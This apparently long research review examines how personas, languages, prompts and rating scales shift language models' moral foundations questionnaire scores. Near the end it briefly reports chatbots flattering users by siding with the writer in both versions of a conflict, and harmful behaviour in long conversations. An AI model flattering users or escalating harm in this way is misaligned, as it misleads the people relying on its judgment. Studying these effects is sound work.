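There is still good reason to think the lean is real. It also appears on the World Values Survey, where the Chinese average did resemble Chinese people most. The models and the Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable. On the MFQ-2, the difference can be traced to one foundation.

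### Care accounts for much of the gap

Haslett and colleagues recalculated the similarities six times, leaving out one foundation each time. Removing care cut the Americans' lead by 0.056, about a third. Removing authority or loyalty increased it, so on those two foundations the models are relatively closer to Chinese people.

Americans rated care highest, and so did both Chinese and American models. Chinese respondents rated the care items about average for them and rated loyalty high. To resemble them, a model would have to rate care lower relative to the other foundations, but Lee and colleagues found that care is one of the two foundations that personas move least.

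Haslett and colleagues suggest that post-training is responsible, since companies everywhere train their assistants to be harmless and the care items are about avoiding harm. They also mention that much of the training text is in English, and that Chinese developers may have trained their models partly on the output of American ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

A national persona can help more when the country's profile is already close to the assistant's. For example, Andersen and Dichas's Norwegian persona moved three models much closer to the national average. Norwegians in their reference sample, a 2021 web panel with slightly too many highly educated people, rate care and fairness about a point higher per item than loyalty, authority and purity. Most assistants show the same pattern without a persona. The Norwegian result isn't comparable with the gains in the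 table because Andersen and Dichas measured distance from an average profile, while disagreement between individuals limits how high Haslett's similarities can go.

### Nineteen countries

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave the MFQ-2 to six open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The prompt contained the task and a short persona naming one of 19 countries, and each model answered 50 times per country. Münker concludes that the models homogenise moral diversity, meaning they answer in much the same way whichever country the persona names.

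Much of the evidence comes from an analysis of variance, which tests whether the average answers to each item differ between countries by more than the variation within each country would produce by chance. The table shows how many items had such a difference at the usual 5% level, and the average of the reported distances from real people in the 19 countries.

| Model | Items with significant country differences (of 36) | Items without a test result | Average distance from people |
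|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 13 | 2.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 1 | 3.49 |
| Mistral 123B | 32 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33 | 0 | 1.14 |

Mistral 7B shows no sign of responding to the country, since chance alone would produce about two significant items out of 36. Its national averages were more spread out than those of Llama 3.1 8B, but its answers evidently varied so much from run to run that the spread could be due to chance. The other five models' answers differed significantly by country on most items. Münker says most results are not significant, but 143 of the 216 model-item pairs show a significant difference.

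The strongest evidence for homogenisation is from Llama 3.3 70B on care. None of its six care items has a test result. Münker attributes such gaps to too few valid answers in one passage and to too little variation in another. The second reason is more likely here, because two of the model's other items have a p-value of 0.456, which is what the test gives when a single answer out of 950 differs from the rest. A model that varies so little could easily have given the same answer every time on each care item, which would make its care ratings identical for all 19 countries. Leaving out Mistral 7B, the country made a significant difference much more often on authority items (29 of 30 tests) than on care items (19 of 30).

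But a significant difference can be very small. With 950 answers per item, a persona's effect is significant even if it explains only about 3% of the variation. Qwen2.5 7B's answers clearly differ between countries, but they might differ far less than the answers of people from those countries.

Münker calls the distances mean absolute differences, but seven of the 114 exceed 4, the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5. The highest is 4.79, for Mistral 7B as an Egyptian. The paper gives no formula, and the code is available only on request, so it remains uncertain what Münker calculated.

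The distances are most likely averages of squared differences, which can go up to 16. The 4.79 would then correspond to a typical error of 2.2 points, and Qwen2.5 7B's distance of 0.36 from Belgians to an error of 0.6. The distances could instead be totals over the six foundations, which can also exceed 4. But then the Belgian figure would mean an average error of just 0.06 points per foundation, which is hard to believe for a small model with a one-line persona.

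The distances don't show the advantage for Western countries that Münker reports, whatever the unit. South Africa has the lowest average distance of all 19 countries, and Ireland has one of the highest. Without Mistral 7B, which has large distances for almost every country, the average distance is 0.90 for the five African countries and 1.17 for the five European ones.

The distances may partly reflect how highly people in each country rate everything. Japan has the largest distance for five models and the smallest for Mistral 7B, while Egypt has the largest for Mistral 7B and a fairly small distance for most of the others. This would make sense if Mistral 7B gave low ratings throughout, the other models gave high ones, and Japanese respondents rated most items lower than Egyptians did. Standardising the ratings, as Haslett and colleagues did, would remove such differences in level.

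Münker's results also can't show whether naming a country brought a model's scores closer to those of that country's people, because the published tables don't include the distance for the same model without a persona or with the wrong country's persona.

### Do models know what people in other countries value?

A national persona can only be as accurate as the model's understanding of the country. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) tested this understanding without role-play by asking models to estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and comparing the estimates with survey data from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies than about others, and stereotyped the Middle East in particular.

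In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, the journal article from the same project, several versions of GPT estimated the "average" person's scores in each country on the six foundations of the MFQ-2. The models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. In a summary for UMass Amherst (2026), Zewail writes that models portray less Western nations as less morally concerned than they are.

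The error on care fits what Haslett and colleagues found, since a model that overestimates how much Chinese people value care will also overstate it when playing a Chinese person. The regional result fits less well with Münker's distances, which show that most models come closer to a country's people when playing Egyptians or Saudis than when playing Irish people. The two projects used different models, and one asked for estimates while the other assigned roles, so it isn't clear which result would hold up in a direct comparison.

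Naming a country seems to help more often than it hurts. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an evaluation in which cultural prompts reduced bias for 71% to 81% of the 107 countries tested.

### Detailed cultural profiles

Writing values into the persona is one way to avoid depending on a model's picture of a country. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, defined ten cultural variables based on the World Values Survey, including religiosity, national pride, trust in other people, attitudes to gender equality and the qualities a person wants children to learn. Each variable has two to four options, giving 93,312 possible profiles.

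OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20B turned each combination into a character description of about 420 words, with a name, a job, a short biography and a sentence or two on each variable. The model then answered all 36 MFQ-2 items at once as that character. Greco and colleagues repeated the work with Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Loyalty, authority and purity scores changed clearly with the cultural profile in all three models, while care, equality and proportionality scores changed much less. To find out which variables mattered, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro rate how strongly each value of each variable goes with each foundation. They then ran a search 50 times for the variables whose ratings best predicted the MFQ-2 scores, and kept those selected in at least 80% of the runs.

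In gpt-oss-20B, the stable predictor of loyalty scores was national pride, and that of purity scores was religiosity. Both links also appeared in the other two models. Authority scores depended on child-rearing values, gender equality, national pride and religiosity. The predictors of care scores varied most between models, with religiosity alone in Qwen3.5-9B and a broader mix in the other two.

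These links are partly built into the prompts. One of the loyalty items is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country", and a character description that dwells on national pride largely determines the answer. Similarly, describing a character as devout largely determines the answer to an item about chastity. The profiles contain no comparable statement about compassion for people who suffer, so some of the stability of care may come from the choice of variables rather than the models.

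Greco and colleagues compared their personas with real people on 36 questions from the World Values Survey, but not on the MFQ-2. Before answering, the model picked a continent, a type of settlement and a level of education for its persona. The researchers then compared each group of personas with real respondents who had the same three characteristics.

The earth mover's distance is the average number of steps along the answer scale that the simulated answers would have to move to match the real ones. If people split evenly between two neighbouring answers and the personas split 70 to 30, the distance is 0.2. For gpt-oss-20B, the average over 45 groups was 0.21. About 90% of the comparisons were below 0.4 and 57% were below 0.2.

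That is a fairly close match, but the personas' descriptions came from questions in the same survey. The match is also hard to judge without knowing how close the model would get with no cultural profile.

The experiment also doesn't test nationality. The researchers specified each character's values and let the model choose a plausible country. It made 17.5% of the characters American and 0.2% Chinese, and nearly 99% of all characters were between 30 and 49 years old. Every combination of values appears once, so rare kinds of people count as much as common ones. To find out whether such profiles improve on "You are from China", researchers could give them the values of actual MFQ-2 respondents from one country and compare the two sets of scores.

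### Changing only the language

An early study by Meltem Aksoy, first released in 2024, tested models in eight languages and showed that their moral foundations scores depend on the language of the questionnaire. According to Haslett and colleagues' summary, models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral rated care, loyalty and purity higher in Western languages such as English and French than in Eastern ones such as Chinese and Japanese.

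The result for loyalty moves the models' scores away from those of Chinese speakers, who rated loyalty highly in the data that Haslett and colleagues used. Models also generally score purity too low for non-Western countries, so asking in Chinese or Japanese, which lowers it further, is unlikely to bring the scores closer.

A model's scores can also move closer to a group's without any change in the model's priorities. Suppose a model rates every item half a point higher in Arabic than in English, perhaps because the translated labels sound milder. Its scores would move closer to those of any group that gives high ratings. A sum of absolute differences would show a large gain, while a correlation would correctly show none.

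Models are also worse at some languages than others, and partial comprehension of an item may lead a model to give a middling answer or its usual one. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of how large this problem could be. It tested 13 open-weight models in six languages. The models had 2 to 70 billion parameters and included Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models from 2026.

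Their most relevant test used 194 moral dilemmas per language, from a dataset in which both the stories and the judgments came from speakers of that language. The models had to choose between two actions in each dilemma. The scores below are weighted F1 values, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 when a model always agrees with the majority of the human judges.

| Language | Agreement with its own speakers |
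|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

If the two actions are correct equally often, choosing by coin toss would score about 0.5 and always choosing the same action would score 0.33. The models' choices in Hindi are therefore very weak evidence of whether they share Hindi speakers' values. The models may have misread the dilemmas or failed to answer in the required format, as happened with the Hindi version of an example that Farid and colleagues print.

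Farid and colleagues rightly argue that translation can't explain the English advantage, since nobody translated these dilemmas. But each language had its own dilemmas, and some sets may have been harder or may have divided the human judges more. In a separate test with translated Chinese dilemmas, the models did best in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. All four scores are near what guessing would give, so the order means little.

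The models' explanations varied less across languages than their decisions did. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B classify the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, their best-performing model. Qwen's reasoning most often weighed consequences in every language except Hindi, where it most often appealed to duties and rules. Qwen may have the same assistant's outlook in most languages, with the language mainly changing how it applies that outlook.

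Farid and colleagues also gave the models the MFQ in different languages. Care scores were high in most languages, the Chinese scores were high and even across all five foundations, and purity stood out in Hindi. They treat these results with caution and note that the chart and its description are based on an earlier set of languages and still need updating for Arabic and Russian. They also had no human scores for comparison.

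A flat profile could reflect either broad moral concern or inattention to the items. The three models that failed the attention check in the Norwegian study also had flat profiles. Including the two check items in every language would help distinguish these explanations, as would reversing the rating scale.

Fluency alone wouldn't guarantee that a model reflects its users' values. Spanish and Arabic text each come from about twenty countries. Some of the training text in any language is also translated or discusses foreign news and films.

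Farid and colleagues looked for traces of this in OLMo-2 32B, a mostly English model with public training data, by searching the data for phrases that also occur in the model's answers. For Chinese answers, 89% of the matching web documents were in Chinese. For Arabic and Hindi answers, most of the ten web pages that matched most often were in English. A shared phrase doesn't prove that a document influenced the model's judgment, but the results show that a model can still draw on English sources when it writes in another language.

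Even when a model's answers differ a lot between languages, the differences may not match those between countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, asked one model in many languages about civic and moral behaviour and compared its answers with two large values surveys. The answers most closely matched those of people in rich Western democracies.

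The effect of language depended on the topic. On offences against civic duty, the model was strict in every language and varied little. On personal and bioethical questions, its answers clustered around the values typical of rich Western countries. On political violence, its answers were more spread out, so a researcher who looked only for variety could have mistaken this distortion for a success.

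## Can a system prompt change the profile without naming a persona?

A system prompt that states a value or an ethical theory can change a model's moral foundations scores without describing any particular person. Details unrelated to morality can change them too. In a 2026 experiment, reversing the rating scale brought two models' profiles closer to people's about as much as a Norwegian persona did.

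### Ethical theories

In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024) told models to follow one of three ethical theories and then gave them the MFQ-30. The utilitarian prompt described "a utilitarian AI assistant" and added, "You believe that optimal actions produce greatest good for the greatest number of people." The deontological prompt described an assistant that believes an action is right if it follows norms, and the virtue ethics prompt described one that tries to act as a virtuous person would. These prompts resemble personas, but the assistants they describe have no age, job, country or political party.

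GPT-4o's scores changed clearly, most under the utilitarian prompt. Mistral 7B's scores changed even more, and were lowest under utilitarianism and highest under virtue ethics. Claude 3 Haiku's scores barely changed. The paper shows the scores only in a chart, so the exact size of these shifts is unknown.

The wording of the questionnaire may explain Mistral's pattern. A strict utilitarian would consider following tradition irrelevant in itself, and would disagree that killing can never be right. The virtue-ethics prompt doesn't list any virtues, but two of the questionnaire's items present compassion and chastity as virtues, and a model giving virtuous-sounding answers can agree with almost every item.

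Claude 3 Haiku's steady profile doesn't show that its moral views were firm. In another experiment in the same paper, models had to respond to a second model's arguments against their choices in ambiguous dilemmas. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their choices most often, and together they did so in almost half of the dilemmas.

### One prompt for each foundation

A year earlier, Abdulhai and colleagues had searched for one-line prompts that would make the DaVinci2 version of GPT-3 put one foundation above the others. They tried about 25 and kept the best for each foundation:

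| Foundation | Best prompt |
|---|---|
| Care | You do not like to cause harm. |
| Fairness | You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity. |
| Loyalty | You would sacrifice yourself for your country. |
| Authority | You believe in traditional roles. |
| Purity | You believe that some people are more important than others. |

Some of these prompts nearly give the model the answer to a questionnaire item. One authority item is about men and women having different roles in society, and one fairness item is about rich children inheriting money while poor children inherit nothing. A prompt can therefore raise a foundation's score by determining the model's answers to one or two of its six items.

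The purity result is odd because the researchers had listed that prompt as a candidate for authority, yet for purity it beat "You believe in purity", "You believe in sanctity" and "You are religious". They suggest that authority and purity may go together in GPT-3's answers. Their selection method could also explain the result. They looked for the prompt that raised a foundation most relative to the other four, so a prompt could win by lowering the others. For example, purity would have no lead if "You believe in purity" raised all five scores to 4.5, but it would be ahead of care and fairness if the belief that some people matter more left purity at 3 and cut those two to 2.

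None of the tested prompts raised fairness without also raising care. Care and fairness scores are also correlated in people, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the model. Authority and purity scores are correlated in people too, at 0.65 in the Norwegian reference sample.

Andersen and Dichas had similar trouble when they tried to raise loyalty without a prompt. They took the difference between a model's internal activity for a sentence about loyalty and for one about betrayal, then added it while the model answered the questionnaire. In Gemma 4, loyalty rose by 5.7 points on a scale from 6 to 36, but authority rose by more than 8 and purity by 5.9. Care and fairness each fell by nearly 8, which left a flatter profile. In the two Qwen3 models, all five foundations ended up within 0.13 points of one another.

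### Stated values in newer models

The newest test of value prompts on the MFQ is also by Andersen and Dichas, who wrote two short system prompts in Norwegian. One describes a person who wants above all to protect the vulnerable and see everyone treated fairly, and who puts individuals before rules and groups. The other describes a person who cares most about loyalty to family and community, respect for institutions, and preserving what earlier generations built. Neither prompt includes demographic details.

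Replacing the first prompt with the second raised Gemma 4's scores on the binding foundations and lowered its scores on the individualizing ones by a combined 32.6 points, an average of 16.3 points per foundation score, or 2.7 points per item on a six-point scale. The average change per item was 1.8 points for Qwen3-14B and 1.7 for Qwen3-8B. Scores for two of the three models that had failed the attention check changed by 0.15 points or less.

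These shifts are very large, since individual Norwegians typically differ from the average by about 0.7 points per item. But the prompts state the values that the questionnaire measures, so the result mainly shows that the models can follow such an instruction. The researchers included these prompts to check this before they tried the Norwegian persona.

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, used an even simpler instruction, "You strongly endorse" or "You strongly reject" followed by a moral value. They tested twelve models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5.2, on the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 statements and scores respondents from −10 to 10 on two axes, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

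Switching the instruction from rejecting authority to endorsing it moved the models 9.1 points towards the authoritarian end on average. The shift was 8.6 points for loyalty and 7.2 for purity. Endorsing care rather than rejecting it moved them 7.3 points to the left and 5.5 towards the libertarian end. These figures compare two opposite instructions, so the shift from a model's default answers would be smaller.

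The names of ethical theories had much less effect. Endorsing utilitarianism moved the average by about one point on each axis, and the direction varied between models. On a measure that equals 1 when every model moves the same way, utilitarianism scored 0.22, compared with 0.96 for authority. When Yuan and colleagues described a utilitarian through answers to specific dilemmas, the score rose to 0.75. A model can evidently interpret the word "utilitarian" in several ways, which may be one reason the three models in the 2024 experiment reacted so differently. No newer study appears to have repeated that experiment's ethical-theory prompts with the MFQ.

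### Unrelated text before the questionnaire

Any text placed before the questions might shift the answers a little, whatever its topic. To measure this, Abdulhai and colleagues put each of 50 randomly chosen dialogues from a collection of books before the questionnaire. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores stayed much the same from one dialogue to the next, while its care and authority scores varied more. PaLM's scores were steadier than DaVinci2's.

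Care was surprisingly among the less stable foundations, whereas later studies found that personas move care and fairness least. The difference may come from DaVinci2's lighter post-training, which could have made it easier for a passage from a novel to change the kind of text the model produced. Irrelevant passages would also be a useful control in persona research. If a passage of the same length moves a score by 0.3 points, a persona that moves it by 0.4 has little effect of its own.

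Small changes to the wording of a system prompt seem to matter less. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) asked models to predict people's survey answers from their other answers. Four versions of the instruction to be a "consistent survey respondent" gave similar results for 100 participants, whereas asking for an inconsistent respondent changed the answers. The study didn't test moral foundations, and the models had half of each person's answers to guide them. A model that answers the MFQ without such information may be more sensitive to wording.

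### Numbers, reasons and rating scales

Researchers also give models different instructions on how to answer. Haslett and colleagues asked for only a number, while Costa and colleagues asked for a number followed by reasons. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate short stories about moral violations and let them add a comment on the line below the number.

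Whether the explanation comes before or after the rating matters more than whether the model gives one. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence the rating only if it comes first. The model has then already committed to an argument when it reaches the rating. This distinction is less clear for models that reason at length before replying, since they may work through the item first even when the visible answer is a single digit.

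A single study can mix the two formats. When a reply didn't start with a number, Costa and colleagues asked again without requiring the number to come first. This could have affected up to 6% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings. No study covered here gave a model the MFQ in both formats to see how much the scores differ.

Reversing the rating scale can matter as much as adding a persona. Andersen and Dichas ran the questionnaire once with 1 as the lowest rating and once with 1 as the highest, then converted the reversed answers back. With the reversed scale, Gemma 4's squared distance from the average Norwegian fell by 48%, from 5.42 to 2.80, and Qwen3-14B's fell by 51%, from 8.98 to 4.42. The Norwegian persona reduced the two models' distances by 44% and 62%. The researchers used the same scales with and without the persona, so their comparison is fair, but a comparison between papers that used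 different scales might not be.

They also tested whether the scores depend on the cue at the end of the prompt, which was the Norwegian word for "Answer". Without any cue, one model almost always chose 1. Across four cues, the ranking of the foundations stayed roughly the same, but the scores changed. They tested only two models, both of which had failed the attention check, so we learn little about models that passed it.

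Showing a model all the items at once instead of one at a time may also change its scores, but no study covered here has a usable comparison of the two.

### When a persona turns refusals into answers

Huang and colleagues reported scores for only three models because the others refused large parts of the questionnaire. Refusals also make it harder to compare conditions within one model, since a model may refuse to give its own opinion but answer as a character. In Haslett and colleagues' study, fewer models consistently refused World Values Survey items when assigned a nationality.

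Suppose a model without a persona rates five of the six care items 5 and refuses to answer the sixth, which asks whether killing can ever be right. Its care score is the average of the five answered items, 5.0. With a persona, it gives the same five ratings and rates the sixth item 1. The score drops to 4.33, which looks like a loss of compassion even though the model changed none of its earlier ratings. To avoid this, researchers can compare only the items the model answered in both conditions and report how many it refused in each.

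Some researchers tell the model not to refuse. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, included "Don't refuse to answer the question" in all their system prompts. This gives more complete data, but the instruction might itself change the answers. A model told to answer may pick the middle of the scale when it would otherwise have refused.

Calculating ratings from probabilities hides refusals. Andersen and Dichas kept only the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6 and rescaled them to add up to 1. If a model had a 95% chance of starting its reply with "I can't" and a 5% chance of starting with a digit, the method would base the rating only on the 5%. Reporting the total probability of the six digits before rescaling would reveal the problem.

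A persona can also change whether a model passes an attention check. With the scale reversed, Qwen3-8B's chance of passing rose from about 30% to 98% when it was given the Norwegian persona. Andersen and Dichas conclude that for some models the questionnaire measures nothing stable until the model plays a respondent. But their persona ends with a sentence saying that the person answers honestly and attentively, and that sentence alone may have caused the improvement. Adding it to a prompt without a persona would test this.

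The same persona also describes the respondent as having a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians. It may therefore match the Norwegian average partly because the word "moderate" would pull extreme ratings towards the middle for any nationality.

### System prompt or user's message?

Developers train chat models to give instructions in the system prompt priority over the user's, so the same sentence could have more effect in the system prompt than in a user message. No study appears to have tested this with the MFQ. The closest evidence is from Neumann and colleagues, who told six models from 2024 something about the user, such as a religion or a political view, and then asked the models to describe 50 demographic groups.

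Each description of a group has a negativity score from 0 to 1. For each group, the table shows how much larger the range of scores across user identities was when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

| Model | Extra range with the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |
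| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.003 |

The effect was larger in each company's bigger model. But the researchers used different text in the two places. They wrote only "I am" and the identity in the user's message, while in the system prompt they wrote that the model was talking to such a person and should answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A model could easily take this as a request to adopt the user's views. Some replies began as though the model itself had the identity, for instance by speaking as someone with a chronic illness. The extra instruction could account for much of the difference, so the table doesn't show the effect of placement alone.

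A fair test would use the same persona sentence in both positions and change nothing else. Until someone runs it, differences in placement remain a possible reason why persona studies have conflicting results.

### What carries over from JEV

Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, compared eight ways of presenting a persona to JEV, a TypeSafe AI model that gives a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. They gave it a 24-item questionnaire on cultural values, such as individualism and respect for hierarchy, with Saudi personas, American personas and no persona.

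They used the difference between the two countries' published scores as a benchmark and measured how far JEV's answers moved in that direction when the persona changed from American to Saudi. In the table, 100% means that JEV's answers moved by the full difference.

| How the request presented the persona | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| In a labelled field, separate from the question | 87% | 62% |
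| In a chat-style instruction ("Imagine you are ...") | 104% | 70% |
| Chat-style, without the order to give only a number | 101% | 65% |
| Chat-style, with all 24 items in one request | 104% | 70% |
| In the third person ("Which answer would they choose?") | 89% | 42% |

In all eight versions, the answers moved in the direction of the benchmark, but how far they moved depended on the version. The same could well be true of the MFQ, so a study that finds a weak persona effect and one that finds a strong effect may differ only in how they phrased the request. A distance near 100% doesn't mean the answers were accurate. JEV also moved in directions the benchmark doesn't include, and got the difference on long-term orientation backwards.

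The third-person version also changed the answers JEV gave without a persona. Those answers were closer to those of its American personas in every version and language except the third person in Arabic, where they fell about halfway between the two countries. The third-person version asks what an unknown respondent would choose rather than what "you" think, so researchers should not treat the two as the same baseline.

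Other parts of the experiment don't apply to chat models. JEV has no separate system prompt and user message, so the labelled field is only a rough equivalent. The chat-style version also changed the wording. JEV can't refuse or give reasons. Unlike a chat model, it answers each question in a request independently, so sending 24 at once was unlikely to make a difference.

### The prompts in consumer products

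No published study appears to have measured a model's moral foundations profile under the system prompts that companies use in consumer products such as ChatGPT. Researchers usually reach a model through its API, the programming interface for developers, which doesn't include the company's consumer prompt. A study could use the system prompts that *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) collected from real products and sorted by topic.

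Other tests give reason to expect a difference. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and through the companies' websites between March and May 2026. They switched memory off and started a new chat for every question. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

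The largest gap between the API and the website was on a moral task. The researchers took 100 personal conflicts from an existing test, each paired with a version that reverses who is in the wrong, and counted how often a model sided with the writer in both versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided this flattery 28 percentage points more often through the API than on the website. For the fast version of Gemini 3 Flash, the gap was 19 points. Testing only the API would have made these chatbots seem more even-handed than they were on the website.

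The researchers then added publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests for five of the models. The average absolute gap in accuracy hardly changed, going from 6.5 to 6.4 points. But agreement between repeated answers fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the 94.8% on the websites. If MFQ ratings also become less consistent with system prompts, measuring moral robustness (R) through the API overestimates it for the products.

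A leaked or published prompt is therefore not enough to recreate a product. It may be incomplete or out of date, and the company may use a different version of the model, filter its replies or choose other settings. Wang, Baumann and colleagues couldn't confirm that the website and the API ran exactly the same model.

The direction of the difference between the product and the API can also vary by model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tracked eight kinds of behaviour, some harmful and some helpful, in long conversations. GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API, where its average level of harmful behaviour was nearly twice that in the ChatGPT interface. In the interface, it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved worse in the interface, though the gap was smaller.

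To measure the profile users encounter, researchers would have to give the questionnaire through the product itself, many times and from several accounts. They could then send the same items through the API, with and without the company's prompt, to see how much of any difference the prompt explains. The product test would still use new chats with memory off, while many people talk to a chatbot that has stored details about them and is already partway through a long conversation.

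## Does a profile measured under a persona predict the model's other moral choices?

A persona prompt can change a model's actions as well as its questionnaire answers. In one early experiment, telling GPT-3 that it was politically conservative cut its average donation to a children's charity from $93 to $24. There is much less evidence that a model's questionnaire scores predict its other choices.

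If a persona changes a model's ratings but not its other moral choices, the profile describes only how the model answers the questionnaire. In that case, a researcher who finds that a persona lowers the care score could not conclude that the model would give harsher advice in that role.

A persona can also change both the scores and the behaviour without the scores predicting the behaviour. Suppose a model gives these results under three personas (the numbers are invented):

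| Persona | Care score | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | $50 |
| B | 4.0 | $20 |
| C | 5.0 | $40 |

The persona clearly affects both the care score and how much the model gives. But persona A has the lowest care score and gives the most. The scores are useful for predicting choices only if personas that score higher on a foundation also make choices that fit it.

### What else a persona changes

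Abdulhai and colleagues ran the donation experiment on the DaVinci2 version of GPT-3. They gave the model one of their political labels or one of the five prompts they had chosen to raise a particular foundation, then told it that it was talking to someone from a non-profit who wanted a donation. The researchers played the non-profit's employee, using lines from a collection of conversations about giving to Save the Children. If the model was willing to give, they offered it a choice of $10, $20, $50, $100 or $250. They ran each prompt 20 times.

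| Prompt | Foundation it was meant to raise | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| You would sacrifice yourself for your country. | Loyalty | $145 ± 6 |
| You believe that some people are more important than others. | Purity | $112 ± 15 |
| You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity. | Fairness | $108 ± 17 |
| You believe in traditional roles. | Authority | $98 ± 36 |
| You are politically liberal. | | $96 ± 8 |
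| No prompt | | $93 ± 15 |
| You do not like to cause harm. | Care | $88 ± 35 |
| You are politically moderate. | | $79 ± 10 |
| You are politically conservative. | | $24 ± 51 |

The $51 error on the conservative prompt's $24 average donation is presumably a standard deviation between runs, because 20 donations between $0 and $250 with that average can't vary enough to give a standard error that large. In that case the standard error is about $11, and the $72 gap between the conservative and liberal prompts is too large to be due to chance.

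The wide spread comes from refusals. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the conservative persona declined to give anything in 7 out of 10 runs, although they describe 20 runs per prompt. If 70% of the donations were zero, the rest averaged about $80, almost the same as under the moderate prompt. The label therefore seems to have had more effect on whether the model gave than on how much. In the published example, the model refuses as soon as the employee asks whether it is interested in protecting children's rights, before anyone mentions a donation.

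The researchers contrast the model's small donations under the conservative prompt with a meta-analysis in which American conservatives gave more to charity than liberals did. They suggest that the model gave so little because the prompt had made its moral foundations profile less like a real conservative's.

The scores predict the donations poorly. Conservatives score higher than liberals on both loyalty and authority, but the loyalty prompt raised giving by more than half, while the authority prompt hardly changed it. The care prompt made no clear difference either, although one would expect care to matter most for a children's charity. The loyalty prompt may have raised giving only because it mentions sacrifice.

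Abdulhai and colleagues show that prompts which change MFQ scores can also change the donations. They conclude that the scores are correlated with behaviour on other tasks, but they don't report whether a higher score on any foundation goes with a larger donation.

DaVinci2 is an old model, but personas affect more than questionnaire answers in newer models too. Demographic personas changed how GPT-4o and three other recent models judged everyday conflicts. Yuan and colleagues, whose models included GPT-5.2, shifted political opinions both by telling a model to endorse or reject a value and by giving it a set of questionnaire answers. The prompt said these answers, which either agreed or disagreed with the six MFQ items for a foundation, showed the model's own moral orientation. The model then took the Political Compass Test.

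In another condition, the answers belonged to someone else, and the model had to predict that person's political views. The table shows how far the average score moved when the answers changed from disagreement to agreement. A positive number means a move to the economic right or towards authoritarianism.

| Foundation | Own views: economic | Own views: social | Another person's: economic | Another person's: social |
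|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 | −5.9 | −4.9 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 | −6.4 | −4.8 |
| Loyalty | +1.8 | +5.4 | +1.8 | +6.6 |
| Authority | +2.9 | +6.8 | +2.8 | +7.5 |
| Purity | +0.6 | +4.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

These directions match the ones that moral foundations theory predicts for people. A model can evidently infer political opinions from moral ones. Its answers shift further on the social axis when it predicts someone else's views, perhaps because the default assistant's own views limit the shift when it answers for itself. When models played a political strategist trying to win over a voter with these moral views, the social shift for authority grew to 9.3 points.

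In this experiment, however, the researchers put the profile in the prompt instead of measuring it. Telling a model that it agrees with six statements about authority is another way of giving it an authoritarian persona. The result therefore doesn't show that the profile a model produces as a jazz pianist, for example, would predict that pianist's politics. The outcome was also measured with a second questionnaire, whose statements about religion and personal values overlap with the topics of the first.

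It is also unclear whether shifts of this size are realistic. Yuan and colleagues recruited 100 people for comparison, but asked them only about utilitarianism and deontology. People who mostly endorsed utilitarian choices were 0.8 points further right economically and 1.9 points more authoritarian than people who mostly rejected them. The models moved by 2.4 and 2.0 points. The economic link seems exaggerated in the models, though some of the difference is expected because the models received one-sided sets of answers, while the people's answers were mixed.

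### Do the scores predict anything?

An early test of prediction, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), used no personas. It compared what GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both released in 2023, said they valued with how they judged particular acts. In each conversation, the model filled in the MFQ-30 and rated how wrong someone's behaviour was in 68 short scenarios, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. Half the conversations began with the questionnaire and half with the scenarios. The researchers held 200 conversations with each model, treated each conversation as a separate participant, and kept 189 from GPT-4 and 158 from Claude.

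They then tested how well the five questionnaire scores predicted the scenario ratings:

| | Variation in scenario ratings explained by questionnaire scores |
|---|---|
| People | 17% to 38% |
| Claude 2.1 | 4% to 10% |
| GPT-4 | 1% to 6% |

Five random predictors would explain about 3% of the variance in samples of this size, so GPT-4's scores were almost useless as predictors. In people, each foundation's score predicted ratings of violations of that foundation, but in GPT-4 only the loyalty score did. In Claude, the purity score predicted ratings for every kind of violation, including unfairness and physical harm, which looks more like general strictness than a concern with purity.

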